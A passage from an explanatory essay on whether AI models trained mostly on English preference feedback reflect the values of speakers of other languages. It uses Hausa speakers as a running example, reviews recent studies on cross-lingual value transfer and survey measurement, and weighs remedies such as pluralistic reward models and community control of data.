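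To see whether models could learn from the data, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They gave each version 900 dilemmas and had GPT-5 Mini score the answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy. They compared the scores with those from an older survey of middle managers in each country. The average error fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). The paper's chart shows these reductions relative to the original model, although the abstract describes them as gains over "strong baselines". Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

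GPT-5 Mini also helped write the training data, so the automated scores may be too generous. The researchers therefore asked 176 people which of two responses was more typical of their country's values:

| Trained model preferred over | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

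The Brazilian results and the overall 57% were not statistically significant. The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 36 prompts on which the models' automated scores differed most. They couldn't recruit enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe through their crowdsourcing platform, so nobody from Zimbabwe, the only African country in the experiment, judged the results.

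The trained models also differed from each other much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. A different training method kept 30%, so part of the loss came from the training rather than the data. PLURAL is good evidence that survey answers contain values a model can learn, but these models are still far from matching the countries they represent.

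### Whether values change with the language of the prompt

A model might already adapt to its users' values when they write in their own language. The best evidence from real use is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026). It analysed 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, controlling for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

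Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often praised people's ideas and work. In English and Russian it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most open about its mistakes in Dutch, and tended most towards polished, confident answers in Indonesian. These differences affect oversight, because a person is more likely to catch an error if the model's answer includes a warning that it may be wrong.

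The four scales behind these comparisons capture only about 15% of the variation in Claude's values. A Claude model assigned the value labels, and Anthropic couldn't fully rule out language bias in the labelling, according to The Decoder, a news site. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the differences, or how many of them its users would want.

A change of values is not necessarily a change towards the speakers' own values. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this directly with 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. They measured how far each model's answer moved from its English one, and whether it moved closer to the answers that speakers of the language had given. The size of the change can run from 0 to 1. Movement towards the speakers can run from −1 to 1, and a negative number means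 that the model moved away from them:

| Model | Size of change, language alone | Movement towards speakers, language alone | Movement towards speakers, when predicting their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Changing the language changed the models' answers, but only Gemini's moved closer to the speakers' views, and only slightly. The models did better when the researchers asked them to predict how a person from a particular country would answer. So they have learned more about people's values in those countries than their ordinary answers reflect. That doesn't mean they should use this information unasked, since someone who writes in Arabic may not share the average Egyptian's views.

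Other studies also find that the language of a prompt doesn't shift models' values in a consistent direction. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' moral judgements varied by language but rarely matched the values of native speakers. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English with Chinese prompts and found no significant difference for most models and values.

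*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three models' advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. When users named their country, writing in its main language instead of English made Claude's advice more group-oriented and Gemini's more individualist, each by 0.14 on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. Both shifts are small, and neither would pass the stricter significance test that the paper applies to its main result. Nigeria had the widest gap between the models' advice and local survey answers, but the study tested Nigeria only in English, so the results provide no evidence about Hausa.

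### How surveys mismeasure a model's values

Many of these studies give a model questions written for people and treat its answers as its values. The results can depend heavily on how the researchers ask. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten survey questions, varying the wording and tone of the instructions, and placed the models on a well-known map of countries' values. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries on the map.

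For 42% of the combinations of model and question, the variation from rewording and random sampling was larger than the differences between models. That share is probably an overestimate, because Nguyen and Ahmad added the two kinds of variation together, which gives the largest possible total. They didn't vary the language of the prompts, but a researcher who uses one translation per question could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language.

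A model's apparent values also depend on how it produces its answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small models with survey respondents. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and the researcher sampled many answers, its average squared difference from Americans was 0.022, similar to the differences between Western countries. When it reasoned but always gave its most probable answer, the difference was 0.188, well over twice that between Germany and Iran, which made the same model look unlike any country.

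Researchers also disagree about how multiple-choice questions distort the results. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which these questions made cultural differences look smaller than they are, and another in which the differences shrank once models' answers no longer favoured particular positions or labels. Open questions about realistic situations are closer to how people use chatbots, but the answers then need to be judged, and an automated judge may be less reliable in some languages than in others.

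### Whether English feedback carries over

The skills a model learns from English feedback largely carry over to other languages, so the shortage of Hausa feedback matters less for skills. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) took a reward model whose preference data were all in English, used it to rank answers that two small models had written in seven European languages, and then trained those models on the rankings. According to two automated judges, the trained models beat the originals in 28 of 30 comparisons across 15 languages, including Welsh and Maltese. The reward model was built on a multilingual language model that already covered the seven languages in which it ranked answers. It might do much worse in a language that its base model barely covers.

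Training against harmful output can carry over to other languages too. *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026) cites a study that used only English preferences to reduce toxic text in 17 languages. In one model, the rate of toxic text fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

Their own tests in Urdu show the limits of those gains. They had models answer 4,445 requests in English and Urdu. The models were less helpful in Urdu, and the gap was larger for requests that annotators had adapted to life in Pakistan than for neutral ones that needed only translation. The main adapted group had only 335 requests. Adapting them changed the subject as well as the language, so the models may have lacked knowledge of Pakistan more than skill in Urdu. Either way, a test made only of translated requests would understate the gap.

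Some training methods improve general knowledge at the expense of local knowledge. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) compared four ways of making a model treat different languages more alike. On average across six languages, all four raised the model's accuracy on general knowledge by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points but lowered it on questions whose answers depend on local customs, by up to 3.4 points. A model that loses local knowledge might, for example, give the American emergency number to someone who asks in Korean. A method that adjusted different layers of the model separately reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it.

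Values can also carry over from one language to another. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, trained two small models on English political statements, making one version of each more left-wing and another more right-wing. The models' opinions moved by similar amounts in German, French, Spanish and Italian as in English, even though the training data was only in English. All five are well-resourced Western languages, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in Hausa.

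Training a model on moral dilemmas in one language can help more in a language with similar word order than in one whose speakers have a similar culture. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model on Korean dilemmas, its score in Hindi, which has similar word order, rose by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi did the same for Korean. Training on Chinese, the culturally closer language, raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean slightly lowered the Chinese one. These are small differences from one model, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on a culturally similar language to supply the missing feedback.

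The optimistic reply is therefore right about much of what makes an answer good, but it doesn't solve the problem of values. Because English feedback also affects the model's answers in Hausa, the tailor is likely to get a more capable model than she would without it, but one whose advice about her nephew reflects the preferences of people who have never been to Kano. Translating English comparisons into Hausa wouldn't change this. According to *CAPO* (2025), such methods often carry over biases from the source language.

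### Testing whose preferences the model learned

A developer can check separately whether skills and values suit a group of speakers:

1. Collect about 100 pairs of answers. In half of them, one answer should be clearly better, for instance because the other contains an error. In the rest, the answers should be equally good but express different values.
2. Have native speakers prepare every pair in Hausa and in English, with the same content.
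3. Ask at least ten Hausa speakers and ten English speakers to judge each pair in their own language. Record an anonymous code for each person.
4. Compare the reward model's choices with each group's choices. Report quality and values separately.
5. Ask the finished chatbot the same questions in several wordings, several times each, and have speakers say which answers they would accept. Don't attribute a difference to language unless it is clearly larger than the differences between wordings.

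If the reward model's scores match Hausa speakers' judgments about quality but not about values, more English feedback is unlikely to help. If the scores match neither, the developer probably needs more Hausa data of every kind.

The developer should also report how often the speakers agree with each other, because no reward model can match everyone when they are split.

### Proposed remedies

The most obvious remedy is a more representative pool of annotators. It would help most with problems that only speakers notice, such as awkward Hausa or a dangerous local product, and less with conflicting values. In the worked example, raising the small group's share from 5% to 20% would still leave X well ahead. A pool that mirrored the world's population wouldn't solve this for most language groups either, since even Arabic speakers would make up less than 5% of it.

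Some researchers propose learning separate preferences instead and combining them openly. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several reward models to the different preferences in a dataset and weights them according to the context of each request. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model for each annotator, with a voting rule that the developer can replace. In the worked example, separate models would give X a lead of 1.39 in the large group and Y a lead of 2.20 in the small one. Weighting the groups by size gives X an average lead of 1.21, while weighting them equally gives Y a lead of 0.41. The data don't show which rule is fair, but people can at least see the rule and object to it.

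Training could also account for how strongly people prefer an answer, which *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) infers from how long they take to choose. This might help a group that cares deeply about a question, but people who read slowly or work in a second language could wrongly appear to have weak preferences.

Separate settings for each community would give users a model closer to local views. They also risk stereotyping, because a model that gives every Hausa speaker the average Hausa answer is inferring a person's opinions from their language. Language is also a poor guide to a person's circumstances. Niger and Nigeria have different laws, so an answer about tax that is correct for a Hausa speaker in one country can be wrong for a Hausa speaker in the other.

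A different approach is to apply the same standards everywhere and vary only the presentation. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes rules that local versions of ChatGPT may not override, including bans on helping with persecution or mass surveillance. Localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. This approach is clearly right for the tailor's levy, because whether she owes it is a matter of fact. It gives less guidance on the question about her nephew, where no fact is in dispute.

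The case for shared standards is strongest where local opinion would harm somebody. If a survey respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains answers defending that view. Agarwal and colleagues chose to preserve such opinions and leave others to decide how to use them. Shared rules can protect a woman whose neighbours hold this view. But the people who write the rules may mistake their own customs for universal principles, so speakers of underrepresented languages need a say in writing those rules.

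### Community control of data, including refusal

Speakers can gain influence earlier if they control the recordings, texts and judgements that a developer needs. In the language projects that UNDP supports in Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, local communities and other stakeholders decide who owns the data, who may use them and how to share any revenue. UNDP presents this as a safeguard against outsiders taking data without benefiting the community. Its account doesn't describe what the communities decided or how they settled disagreements, so it is better evidence that such arrangements exist than that they work.

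The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, published in 2026, describes a much larger effort, a joint commitment by several organisations. The goal is for an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The page lists about 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, along with African groups such as Masakhane and Data Science Nigeria. They plan to build shared datasets, track progress with benchmarks and invest in local organisations.

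This could fill many of the gaps in speech recognition and basic language ability. But the goal is about using AI, and the commitment doesn't mention preference comparisons, appeals or any other way for speakers to change a model's behaviour. The partners could meet the commitment with models that are fluent in Hausa but reflect values that Hausa speakers had no part in choosing.

The partners promise open licences, which let any developer use the data, but they also promise to protect consent and data sovereignty, meaning a community's authority over its own data. These promises are in tension because once a dataset is public under an open licence, its contributors have little practical power to withdraw it, charge for it or forbid a particular use. Communities therefore need to decide on these terms before publication. Some may prefer a licence that lets local developers use the data freely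 but requires large companies to negotiate.

Consent means little unless a community can also refuse, and neither UNDP nor the Gates Foundation explains what would happen if a community did. Refusal can protect sacred or private material, and it may win better terms when a developer needs something scarce, such as recordings of an unwritten language. But it is likely to backfire as a way to change a model's values. If the small group in the worked example withdraws, the pooled preference for X rises from 76.5% to 80%. The developer can still use public text, and whatever the model carries over from its English training, to release a model that answers in Hausa.

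Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, also argues that governments should refuse to buy AI systems that haven't been shown to work in the languages the public uses, and that communities should be paid to lead the work on datasets. A tax office could include both conditions in its contract and also require the supplier to accept corrections from Hausa speakers.

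### Disagreement within a language community

One objection to all of these remedies is that speakers of one language disagree with each other, as people within each country did in the Community Alignment survey by Zhang and colleagues. A Hausa reward model can hide a minority's views just as a global one does. If 90% of its comparisons favour Y, Y gets a lead of 2.20, and a Hausa speaker who thinks the tailor should hire the best worker has no more influence than the small group had before. Community control can have the same effect if the people who negotiate over the data are mostly older men from one city.

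This objection is a good reason to distrust any model said to hold "Hausa values", but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the existing pool of annotators, who also disagree among themselves. The same standards for facts, safety and the right to complain should apply in every language. But when reasonable people disagree, as they do about the nephew, the chatbot could explain the main considerations and ask the tailor what matters most to her. Developers would still need Hausa speakers of different ages, sexes, regions and beliefs to check that it describes each view fairly, because a model trained mostly on one side's preferences may present the other side badly.
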